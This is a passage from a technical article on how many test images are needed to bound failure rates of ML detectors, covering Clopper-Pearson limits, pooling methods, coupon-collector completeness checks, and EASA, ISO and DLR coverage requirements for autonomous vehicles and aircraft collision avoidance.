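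(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, so *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 images are enough if none fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few images, but a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It can also be used to calculate a limit from test results. If 60 images all pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/60, or 5%.

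The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a passing model has a failure rate below 1%, because that also depends on how good such models usually are.

Some requirements are far too strict to verify with this method. Wiesbrock discusses a train that may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 10⁸ cases. Showing this directly would take about 300 million independent images of people on tracks, with no misses.

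### When some tests fail

One failure in 299 images doesn't prove that the failure rate is above 1%, but the zero-failure formula no longer applies. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the binomial distribution instead. With *k* failures in *n* images, the upper limit is the rate *u* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *u*ʲ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over *j* = 0, …, *k*.

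With *k* = 0, this reduces to (1 − *u*)ⁿ = α. One failure in 299 images gives an upper limit of 1.6%. A two-sided interval allows a probability of α/2 at each end, so three failures in 300 images give a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

Engineers can also decide in advance to tolerate a few failures and test more images to compensate. Passing any of the four plans below shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The plans differ in how often a good model passes.

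| Failures allowed | Images | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The engineers have to choose the plan before they see any results. Suppose they test 299 images, find one failure, and then add 174 images to reach the 473 that the next plan requires. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this improvised procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

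Wiesbrock gives two approximate formulas for planning. One finds the number of images that would estimate a failure rate to within ±*d*:

*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² *p̂*,

where *p̂* is the measured failure rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It breaks down when there are no failures, because *p̂* = 0 gives *n* ≥ 0. The other formula tests whether the true rate is near an expected value *p* or as high as the limit *p*₀:

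*n* ≥ [*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

Here *z*₁ sets the risk of rejecting a good model and *z*₂ sets the risk of accepting a bad one. With both risks at 5% (*z* = 1.645), distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from a limit of 1% takes 3,129 images. That is ten times as many as the zero-failure plan, which would reject a model with a 0.5% failure rate 78% of the time.

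### From one cell to the Bosch model

For a limit of 1%, testing 299 images in each of the 9,216 cells of the Bosch intersection would take 2,755,584 images. A limit of 0.1% would take 27.6 million. PICT's 21 pairwise tests would need only 6,279 images (21 × 299) for a limit of 1%, but they would support a much weaker claim.

The pair "evening, dry street" occurs in 576 cells. Time of day and street condition have 20 combinations and there are only 21 tests, so at least 19 of them appear in just one test each. All 299 images of a dry street in the evening would therefore probably come from a single cell, with the same sky, pose and contrast. They would bound the failure rate in that cell but not in the other 575. Pairs of yes/no attributes appear in several tests, so their bounds apply to a mixture of cells.

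A different design supports a broader claim with slightly fewer images. The engineers would take 299 images of each combination of time of day and street condition, 5,980 in total, and choose the other eight attributes at random for every image, within the constraint. Every other pair would then almost certainly appear at least 299 times, since even the rarest would be expected to appear about 399 times. The images would come from about 4,300 cells, so each pair's bound would apply to an average over all its allowed contexts. This design suits a renderer, which can build a new scene for every image, but a recording team would find 21 fixed scenes much easier.

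A detector can satisfy even this bound and still have a serious fault. If it failed on every image in one of the 576 cells with a dry street in the evening and on none in the others, the average failure rate for that pair would be only 0.17%.

### Many claims at once

With 321 pairs, some bad ones are likely to pass by luck. If 40 pairs had a failure rate of exactly 1% and each had 299 images, about two of the 40 would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of claims, so for 321 pairs α falls from 0.05 to 0.05/321. This raises the requirement from 299 to 873 images per pair, or 18,333 for the 21 tests. For 9,216 cells, the correction requires 1,207 images per cell, or 11.1 million in total. It is valid even if the same images count towards several pairs.

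Engineers need to correct for testing many pairs if they publish a list of the pairs that passed and want 95% confidence that the whole list is right. They don't need the correction if they will release the detector only when every pair passes. A detector with a bad pair could then be released only if that pair passed, and the chance of that is at most 5% even without the correction.

However, requiring every pair to pass can reject good detectors. A detector with a 0.1% failure rate on every pair would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through all 6,279 images without a failure. Allowing up to three failures in each of the 21 tests, with 773 images per test, would raise its chance of passing to 84% but require 16,233 images.

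### Video frames

These numbers assume independent images, so engineers who use several frames from each video clip need more images. They can correct the numbers by multiplying by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the same factor that described the extra variation between drives with clean and dirty lenses. With *m* = 30 frames per clip and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between failures in the same clip, the factor is 15.5, so they need 299 × 15.5, or about 4,635 frames, from 155 clips.

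Longer clips hardly help, because a clip of any length is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent images, which is two in this example. Taking one frame from each of 299 clips would require far less labelling, but nearly twice as many clips.

The correction is approximate because it comes from a formula for variance, not for the chance of seeing no failures. Suppose the average failure rate is 1%. If the detector never fails in most clips and fails on about half the frames in the others, 150 clips are enough, close to the 155 above. If the clips' failure rates follow a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, 75 clips are enough, because more clips contain at least an occasional failure. The correction therefore overestimates the number of clips needed in both cases, provided the engineers haven't underestimated ρ.

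### Borrowing information from other cells

If a detector's miss rate is 3% at night and 2% in rain, engineers can guess roughly what it will be on a rainy night before testing any images of one. Statistical models use this idea to estimate the failure rate in cells with few images. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on a standard formula from survey statistics:

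estimate = γ × (rate measured in the cell) + (1 − γ) × (rate predicted from other cells), with γ = σ² / (σ² + *d*).

Here *d* is the sampling variance of the measured rate, and σ² is the variance of the cells' true rates around their predictions. More images make *d* smaller, which gives the cell's own result more weight.

The estimate can be far too low when a cell has few images and the main effects predict its miss rate badly. In the invented detector with a three-way interaction, the miss rate at night in rain with low contrast was 40%, but the main effects predicted 7%. Suppose that cells usually lie within about 3 percentage points of their predictions (σ = 0.03), and that the detector misses two of five images in this cell. Then *d* is about 0.07 × 0.93 / 5 = 0.013, γ is 0.065, and the estimate is 9.1%, just inside the limit of 10%. With 20 misses in 50 images, the estimate would be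 20%, which is well above the limit but still half the true rate.

Most of the research on such models concerns fairness, where the cells are groups of people. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups defined by gender, age and race have fewer than ten patients.

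In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) model how a classifier's scores depend on the correct answer, the patient's group and other information about the patient. They then calculate each group's error rate from scores simulated with the model. On samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, this improved the estimates most in small groups. But when the true scores depended on interactions that the model left out, its estimates were much worse than those from each group's own data. They therefore check the model on held-out data and, for any group it fits badly, use the estimate from that group's own data instead.

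Herlihy and colleagues model the error rate directly, so their method also works for systems without scores. They fit a linear regression with a term for each attribute value and one for each group. The lasso, a penalty on the size of the terms, sets many of them to zero. With no penalty, the model gives each group its measured rate, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same rate. Cross-validation chooses a penalty in between. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still, but missed the true value too often.

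Narrowing an interval by 20% is a modest improvement. It is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many images, because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. That would be useful in a cell with 200 images, but wouldn't make up for having only five.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) models each group's error rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute value, effects for combinations of values, and a deviation specific to the group. It estimates the typical size of each kind of effect from the data. Most of the improvement came from the overall level and the single-attribute effects. Adding effects for pairs of attribute values made the estimates slightly worse when the method used data from only one setting.

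*SureMap* can also combine results from several users of the same model. For an income classifier tested in 50 US states and territories, this typically halved the estimation error compared with using only each group's own data. A team testing a detector in a new city might similarly benefit from results in other cities. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method makes groups look more alike than they are, which could lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

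Heavy pooling affects the smallest groups most and is also riskiest for them. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational testing, found that heavy pooling increased estimation error for groups averaging about two students per state when the other groups differed from them.

Kawano and colleagues add a way to use images that nobody has checked. Suppose a cell has 2,000 images and, according to a larger offline model, the detector missed the pedestrian in 6% of them. People check a random 200 and find a miss rate 2 percentage points higher than the offline model's estimate for the same 200, so the corrected estimate for the cell is 8%. A poor offline model makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Kawano and colleagues then smooth the corrected estimates across cells. On a language-model benchmark and on conversations that people had rated, the smoothed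 estimates were better than those from each group's data alone.

The correction works only if people check a random sample. In one experiment, Kawano and colleagues sampled conversations so that responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as others. The resulting bias persisted as the sample grew, while the intervals narrowed and missed the true value more often. A fleet operator would have the same problem if most of the checked images came from drives that someone had complained about.

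All these methods estimate rates well on average. But they assume that each cell resembles the others to some extent, so none of them can replace 299 passed images as evidence about one particular cell.

### Letting a decision tree choose the cells

Using fewer cells also reduces the number of test images needed. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes adding to a trained model a separate component that estimates how uncertain each output is in the current situation. The component uses a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by whichever property, such as rain or darkness, best separates correct outputs from wrong ones. Each leaf of the tree is a cell. The engineers then use fresh data to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in each leaf.

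*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes a decision tree with at most eight levels of splits for a network that reads traffic signs. Pruning left at least 200 calibration samples in every leaf, and the upper limits on the error rate had a confidence of 99.9%. At that confidence, the lowest possible limit for a leaf with 200 samples is 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or 3.4%, even if the network makes no errors there. A limit of 1% would take 688 samples with no errors.

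Eight levels of splits allow at most 256 leaves, so 200 samples per leaf would total at most 51,200, compared with 1.8 million for the 9,216 Bosch cells. The tree needs far fewer samples because it splits only on attributes that made a visible difference in its training data. If dirty lenses were rare in those data, the tree probably won't split on lens dirt, and a leaf's limit will apply only to the mixture of clean and dirty lenses in the calibration data. Each limit also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so with 256 leaves the confidence that all of them hold at once could be as low as 74%.

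Fitting the tree and calculating the limits on the same data would make the limits too low, because the fitting would favor leaves that happened to contain few errors.

### Kinds of obstacle that nobody has listed

Bounds for known cells don't show whether a whole kind of obstacle is missing from the list. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) addresses this for driverless freight trains, using the coupon collector's problem. A collector who gets a random coupon in each packet wants to know how many packets it will take to get every type. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number is

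E(*X*) = ∫ [1 − (1 − e^(−*p*₁*x*)) × … × (1 − e^(−*p*ₗ*x*))] d*x*, from *x* = 0 to infinity.

The packets here are images of obstacles on tracks, and the coupon types are classes of image that the network recognises as obstacles. The classes come from analysing the network. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without affecting the network's output. Engineers draw random images from a large database until they have seen every class, and repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is. They then suppose the network always misses one more class, which has probability *p*ᵤ. They calculate how much testing would almost certainly include an image from this class, and do that much. If no such image turns up, they conclude at the chosen confidence that their list of classes was complete.

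With ten equally common classes, a collector needs 29 images on average to see them all, and 51 to be 95% sure of doing so. But if the supposed extra class makes up 0.1% of obstacles, being 95% sure of seeing it takes 2,995 images, the same as the zero-failure bound for 0.1%. The 2023 study presents the method as a more promising alternative to counting misses, which it describes as impractical for very small error probabilities. For a rare class, though, the method doesn't reduce the number of images needed. It also can't find an obstacle that is missing from the database, such as a fallen catenary mast that nobody has photographed.

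In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) present a related test that gives an upper confidence limit on a network's remaining error probability. They argue that showing the tests have covered the network thoroughly requires using its internal classes. Wiesbrock objects to a similar method because it assumes that the training and validation data are complete and representative, so it can't detect bias in them.

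Later work applies the coupon collector's problem to other kinds of list. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses repeated simulation to estimate how many samples would include every known category of motorway scenario with a chosen certainty. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) calculates how many random tests would find every vulnerable region of a system's parameter space, allowing for tests that hit none of them. If two regions have probabilities of 1% and 2%, the chance that 300 tests miss at least one is

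0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.98³⁰⁰ − 0.97³⁰⁰ = 5.1%.

Nearly all of this comes from the rarer region. If all 9,216 Bosch cells were equally likely, then by the same theory it would take about 89,450 random images on average to cover each cell at least once.

The freight-train study also needs fewer test images because it uses two detectors, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program. If each misses at most 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle at most 0.16% of the time. Showing the 0.16% limit directly would take 1,871 images without a joint miss, while showing the 4% limit for each detector takes only 91 images without a miss. Each detector's limit is shown at 97.5% confidence so that the combined confidence is 95%.

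The saving requires the two detectors to miss obstacles independently. Suppose all the misses occur in the 10% of images with fog, where each detector misses 40% of obstacles. Even if the detectors are independent within the fog, both miss 16% of foggy obstacles, or 1.6% of all obstacles, which is ten times the figure calculated by assuming independence overall. According to the study, the sensors should recognise badly degraded images and stop the train, so such weather shouldn't cause undetected failures. The study also proposes a statistical test of whether the two detectors rely on the same pixels.

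### The overall failure rate

A customer may care most about how often the detector will fail in use. To calculate this, engineers need an operational profile, which gives the probability *w*ᵢ that an input in real use falls in cell *i*. If *p̂*ᵢ is the failure rate measured on *n*ᵢ random images from that cell, the estimated overall rate and its variance are

θ̂ = Σ *w*ᵢ*p̂*ᵢ and Var(θ̂) = Σ *w*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *n*ᵢ.

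One more image in cell *i* reduces the variance by about *w*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ². The best allocation makes this reduction equal in every cell, so *n*ᵢ should be proportional to *w*ᵢ√(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)). So common cells and cells with high failure rates get more images. The engineers don't know the failure rates in advance, but a small pilot test can estimate them roughly.

In this invented example, they have 10,000 images to divide among four conditions, and the overall failure rate is 1.05%.

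| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Images in proportion to use | Best allocation | Equal allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day, clear | 80% | 0.5% | 8,000 | 6,328 | 2,500 |
| Night, clear | 12% | 2% | 1,200 | 1,884 | 2,500 |
| Day, fog | 7% | 3% | 700 | 1,339 | 2,500 |
| Night, fog | 1% | 20% | 100 | 449 | 2,500 |
| Standard error of the overall rate, percentage points | | | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.120 |

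For estimating the overall rate, the best allocation is only slightly better than following the profile. The choice matters much more for the night fog estimate. Its standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 images, 1.9 with 449 and 0.8 with 2,500. A team that must make claims about each condition as well as the overall rate may reasonably prefer equal numbers.

Errors in the profile can matter more than sampling error. If night fog made up 2% of use instead of 1%, and clear days made up one percentage point less, the overall failure rate would be 1.25%. That is a difference of about two standard errors, and testing more images would not reveal it.

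The variance formula is also misleading for cells with no failures, because a measured rate of zero gives a variance of zero even if the cell contains only five images. Clopper-Pearson limits avoid this, but adding them up across cells gives a very cautious combined limit. If 21 cells each had 299 passes and no failures, the combined limit would be 1%. If the same 6,279 images were a random sample of real use, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.05%.

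Engineers can also apply the weights to existing tests, as Wiesbrock suggests. In the cats and dogs example, weighting either set of 1,000 results by the actual ratio in Germany would correct the expected accuracy, but the estimate would be less precise than one from a representative sample of the same size. The tests with 900 dogs would be about as precise as 465 random images, and those with 900 cats about as precise as 335.

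An acceptable overall miss rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. Wiesbrock describes a system that misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets a limit of one in 10⁸, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock therefore argues for testing the requirement separately for each group, which means 300 million images per group.

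Weighting cannot make up for cells with no test images, because their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate is therefore uncertain by their whole share of use. If the team in the example had no images of night fog, it could say only that the overall rate was between about 0.85% and 1.85%, even if it knew the failure rates in the other three conditions exactly. Unless engineers make assumptions about the untested cells, they can show an overall rate below 0.1% only if those cells make up less than 0.1% of use. If all the Bosch cells were equally common, the 21 pairwise tests would cover at most 0.2% of use.

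## What safety standards and regulators ask of coverage

Manufacturers can't decide on their own how much testing is enough, because an assessor or regulator has to accept their evidence. Standards for cars and guidance for aircraft both call for data that cover the intended operating conditions. The aviation guidance mentions pairs of conditions but doesn't specify a level of coverage.

### Standards for road vehicles

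ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Cheng and colleagues accept its advice to analyse equivalence classes, but they reject the simplest measure of success, one data point in every class, because the number of classes grows exponentially.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a low sun may blind a camera that is working as designed. If that leads to hazardous behaviour, the low sun is a triggering condition, and the standard expects engineers to look for such conditions and test the vehicle's response to them. Each such condition is a candidate for the domain model. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation that works on vehicle testing, considers the standard insufficient for data-driven AI and notes that specifying an ODD mathematically is complex.

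ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties a dataset should have under the standard, including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. A complete dataset covers the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data, and has all its metadata. If a vehicle may drive at night, a dataset without night images is incomplete. For independence, neighbouring frames of one video must not be split between the training and test sets.

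Engineers decide how to turn these properties into checks, and the checks can be undemanding. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. The equivalence classes they use to test this requirement sort whole datasets by size. A dataset of 11,000 annotated images passes, one of 9,000 fails, and one of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated also fails. Because the check ignores what the images show, 10,000 annotated images of the same sunny street would pass. To test the system itself, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest equivalence classes for the algorithms that process data before and after the network, which are closer to ordinary software.

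Another of their requirements limits pedestrian occlusion in the dataset to 70%. The boy behind the van might well be more occluded than that. Engineers could defend leaving him out if another sensor would detect him, but they would need separate evidence that it would.

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the type approval of automated driving systems. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) provides an addendum on testing and the operational design domain (ODD).

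### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Under each objective, EASA lists "anticipated" means of compliance, which are the kinds of evidence it expects to accept.

| Item | What it concerns | What EASA expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DM-07-1 | Completeness of the data | A review against the requirements and the defined ODD |
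| DM-07-2 | Representativeness of the data | Independent samples that follow "the right distribution" |
| DM-08 | Final check of the data | "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" |
| LM-16 | Final check of the trained model | "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" |
| IMP-12 | Final check of the component that contains the model | The same coverage of pairs |

DM-08 adds that the coverage must have the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness, without giving a figure.

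The wording about pairs is also open to interpretation. The ten attributes of the Bosch intersection form 45 pairs, but their values form 321 allowed pairs, and a combinatorial tester would cover all 321. The applicant chooses how many values each attribute has. Giving rain six values instead of two would add 100 pairs of values and raise the minimum number of tests from 20 to 30.

To assess whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, with one dimension per operating parameter, and counting the data points in each. These hypercubes are the cells of a domain model. EASA warns that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images, because no one can codify every possible background. It also describes a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. This function needs no labels, but a recording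 team can't work out what to photograph from a low probability, just as it can't from a gap in an autoencoder's coordinates.

The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, funded a project called MLEAP on this problem. According to EASA's guidance, the project found that engineers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert judgement. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* includes a grid for choosing among the methods. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

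EASA is now turning the guidance into rules and sets out the aims of this work in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In November 2025 it issued a first proposal, which it describes as detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the specifications to each area of aviation. When EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed only the first proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that month that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present.

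### Five steps to a list of empty cells

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried to turn DM-08 into a procedure. In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues proposed five steps:

1. Group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter.
2. Analyse how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies follow from physics, while engineers have to estimate others from data.
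3. Turn the dependencies into constraints that remove impossible or non-critical combinations. Removing combinations merely because they are improbable requires the regulator's agreement.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Check that every remaining combination of bins contains at least one data point. Turn the missing combinations into new scenarios, run them, and check again.

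The method was applied to VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system used earlier as an example of low coverage. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its five inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time to closest approach, and the previous advisory.

| Stage | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
| All five inputs, 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 | 55,296,000 |
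| Intruder's vertical rate and previous advisory fixed | 192,000 |
| After the constraints | 76,416 |
| Present in the data | 2,001 |

No grouping was necessary with so few inputs. The first constraint comes from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend. With τ seconds left, a dangerous encounter is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

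The altitude limit is 633 feet at ten seconds before closest approach. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range of 1,500 feet remains relevant. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which is half of the 192,000 combinations. The altitude limit then removes another 19,584. Together the two constraints cut the space by 60%, but fixing two inputs had already cut it by 99.7%. Fixing them was reasonable for these simulations, in which the intruder always flew level, but the result doesn't cover an intruder that climbs.

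The second constraint may discard safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues say that none of the constraints do. An encounter is safe to exclude only if bad advice couldn't make it dangerous. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending, with 20 seconds left. The method excludes this case because the aircraft are moving apart vertically. But if the network wrongly advised a climb, the pilot's aircraft could reach the intruder's altitude in time to collide.

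Requiring every combination is also much stricter than requiring every pair. The three remaining parameters have 8,296 allowed pairs of values, and fewer than 5,000 well-chosen data points could cover them all. The phrase "whole ODD" in DM-08 supports requiring every combination, while LM-16 supports requiring every pair.

Even the stricter reading requires only one data point per cell. Bounding each cell's failure rate at 1% would take 299 data points per cell, or about 22.8 million for all 76,416 cells.

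One point in a cell is better evidence for this network than it would be for one that uses a camera. The network receives altitude, vertical rate and time as numbers, and two points in the same cell differ by at most 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second. Two photographs in the same cell of the Bosch model can differ in almost every pixel. The method also requires parameters that engineers can put in order. They can do this for time of day by converting it to a level of illumination, but the distinction between pedestrian, jogger and cyclist needs separate treatment.

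Stefani and colleagues compare their method with ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace. ForMuLA also divides the ODD into subspaces and checks that each contains enough examples, but it demonstrates this only for mission patterns against operating environments and assesses the result visually from a plot. Another alternative, the CACTus framework by Diemert and colleagues (2023), uses combinatorial testing and expert judgement to reduce the ODD to a manageable set of scenarios. CACTus is closer to EASA's wording about pairs and suits unordered attributes better, but it doesn't measure whether the scenarios occur in realistic proportions.

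### Why the chi-squared test fails on large datasets

A second paper from the same group, published in August 2026, deals with those proportions. Stefani and colleagues choose a target distribution for each parameter and then compare the dataset with these targets. They prefer to take the targets from real-world data, followed in order of preference by simulations, a physical assumption, and experts.

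EASA names the chi-squared test as one way to do this, and ForMuLA used it to compare the durations of flight phases with their targets. If the target puts a share *p*ᵢ of the data in bin *i*, and *O*ᵢ of the *n* data points are there, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *np*ᵢ)² / (*np*ᵢ).

Suppose the pilot's aircraft should be above the intruder in half of the data, and is above it in 50.2%. With 1,000 data points, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 1.97 million, the size of the DLR dataset, χ² is 31.5, and the data fail the test. The deviation is equally harmless in both cases, but the larger sample makes it detectable. The test also assumes that the data points are independent, but successive moments of one simulated flight are not.

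Stefani and colleagues therefore use two measures of how large a deviation is. One is Cramér's V, which for this comparison is √(χ²/*n*). It is 0.004 in the example at either sample size. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the share of the data in bin *i*. It is zero when the data match the target exactly, and grows quickly when the data hardly ever reach a bin that the target says they should. EASA sets no limits for either measure, so they propose their own, adapting conventional effect sizes for V.

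| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | under 0.05 | under 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes if every bin contains data and both measures reach a required level, such as "good". The method was tried on the vertical system and on a horizontal one that advises turns.

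| System | Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical | Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Vertical | Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal | Range to intruder | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Horizontal | Bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
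| Horizontal | Intruder's speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass. The relative altitudes fill nearly 90% of the bins but cluster around zero, whereas the target spreads them widely. So a dataset can cover most of a range and still have the wrong proportions. But the target was an expert's assumption, and Stefani and colleagues suggest that real encounters may also cluster near zero.

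The ratings deserve some caution because they depend on the share assigned to empty bins. A single empty bin would otherwise make the divergence infinite, so each one gets a share of one in a million. A dataset that filled 95 of 100 bins evenly and left five empty would then have a divergence of 0.41, or "poor". A share of one in 10,000 would make it 0.18 ("moderate"), and one in a billion would make it 0.76 ("fail").

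Some of the published values are also inconsistent. For small deviations, *D* is close to V²/2, so the V of 0.0212 for the range to the intruder implies a divergence of about 0.0002, but the published value is 0.0236. If that divergence is right and both measures use the same bins, V should be about 0.22, which is only "moderate", and the parameter would fail.

Checking each parameter separately can also miss errors in how often conditions occur together. If half of operation is at night and half is in fog, independently of each other, a quarter of the images should show fog at night. A dataset with fog only by day could match both targets and contain no such images. Pairwise coverage would detect the missing combination, but a single image of fog at night would satisfy it, far short of the required quarter.

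Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness, because correcting the distribution means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations. But adding data can't remove a combination, so a complete dataset would stay complete. Adding examples of rare combinations does disturb the distribution. The University of Warwick's OASISS framework for self-driving datasets uses the opposite order. For example, if a vehicle will operate in London, the framework first checks that the data include snow, even if the vehicle's makers didn't design it for snow. It then checks how often each situation occurs. Using separate test sets for the two purposes would avoid the conflict, as would weighting the results by an operational profile.

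### Coverage in a safety case

Engineers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend tracing each safety requirement to a requirement on the data, then to a measurable indicator and the evidence for it. For a pedestrian detector at the Bosch intersection, the argument might include these claims:

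| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The test set contains every allowed pair of values | Pairwise coverage of 100%, justified constraints and checked labels |
| The detector seldom fails in any listed condition | Results on enough random images from each condition |
| The detector seldom fails overall | Results on representative data, or results weighted by an operational profile |
| The model includes the attributes that matter | Hazard analysis, expert review and failures found in use |

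A coverage figure directly supports only the first claim. It helps support the second by showing that every listed condition was tested, but that claim also depends on the test results. Stefani and colleagues explain the difference with a model by Voas from ordinary software testing. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the program's internal state becomes wrong as a result, and the error reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these requirements. They suggest planting faults in the system to check whether the tests in a cell would detect them.

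A common objection to coverage targets is that they encourage teams to fill cells just to raise the percentage. In VerticalCAS, for example, one simulated data point in each of the 74,415 empty cells would raise coverage from 2.6% to 100%, even if the network gave the wrong advice every time. A team could also raise coverage without new data by using wider bins or adding constraints. Because every cell counts equally, teams may spend much of their effort on situations that rarely occur.

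Defenders can reply that rare situations are often the reason for testing by cells. The April method also lets engineers drop a cell that is too improbable to matter, if the regulator consents. Fixing the rules in advance makes manipulation harder. The August paper forbids changing the number of bins to pass its test, and EASA advises applicants to set the requirements for judging representativeness before they choose a technique, so that they avoid justifying the result afterwards.

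This reply works better for the list of empty cells than for the percentage. With the list, an assessor can ask why a cell is empty, whether the constraint that removed its neighbour is sound, and what happened in the tests that filled the others. An assessor can't learn any of this from a score of 97%, and the missing 3% could be every image of a child at night.
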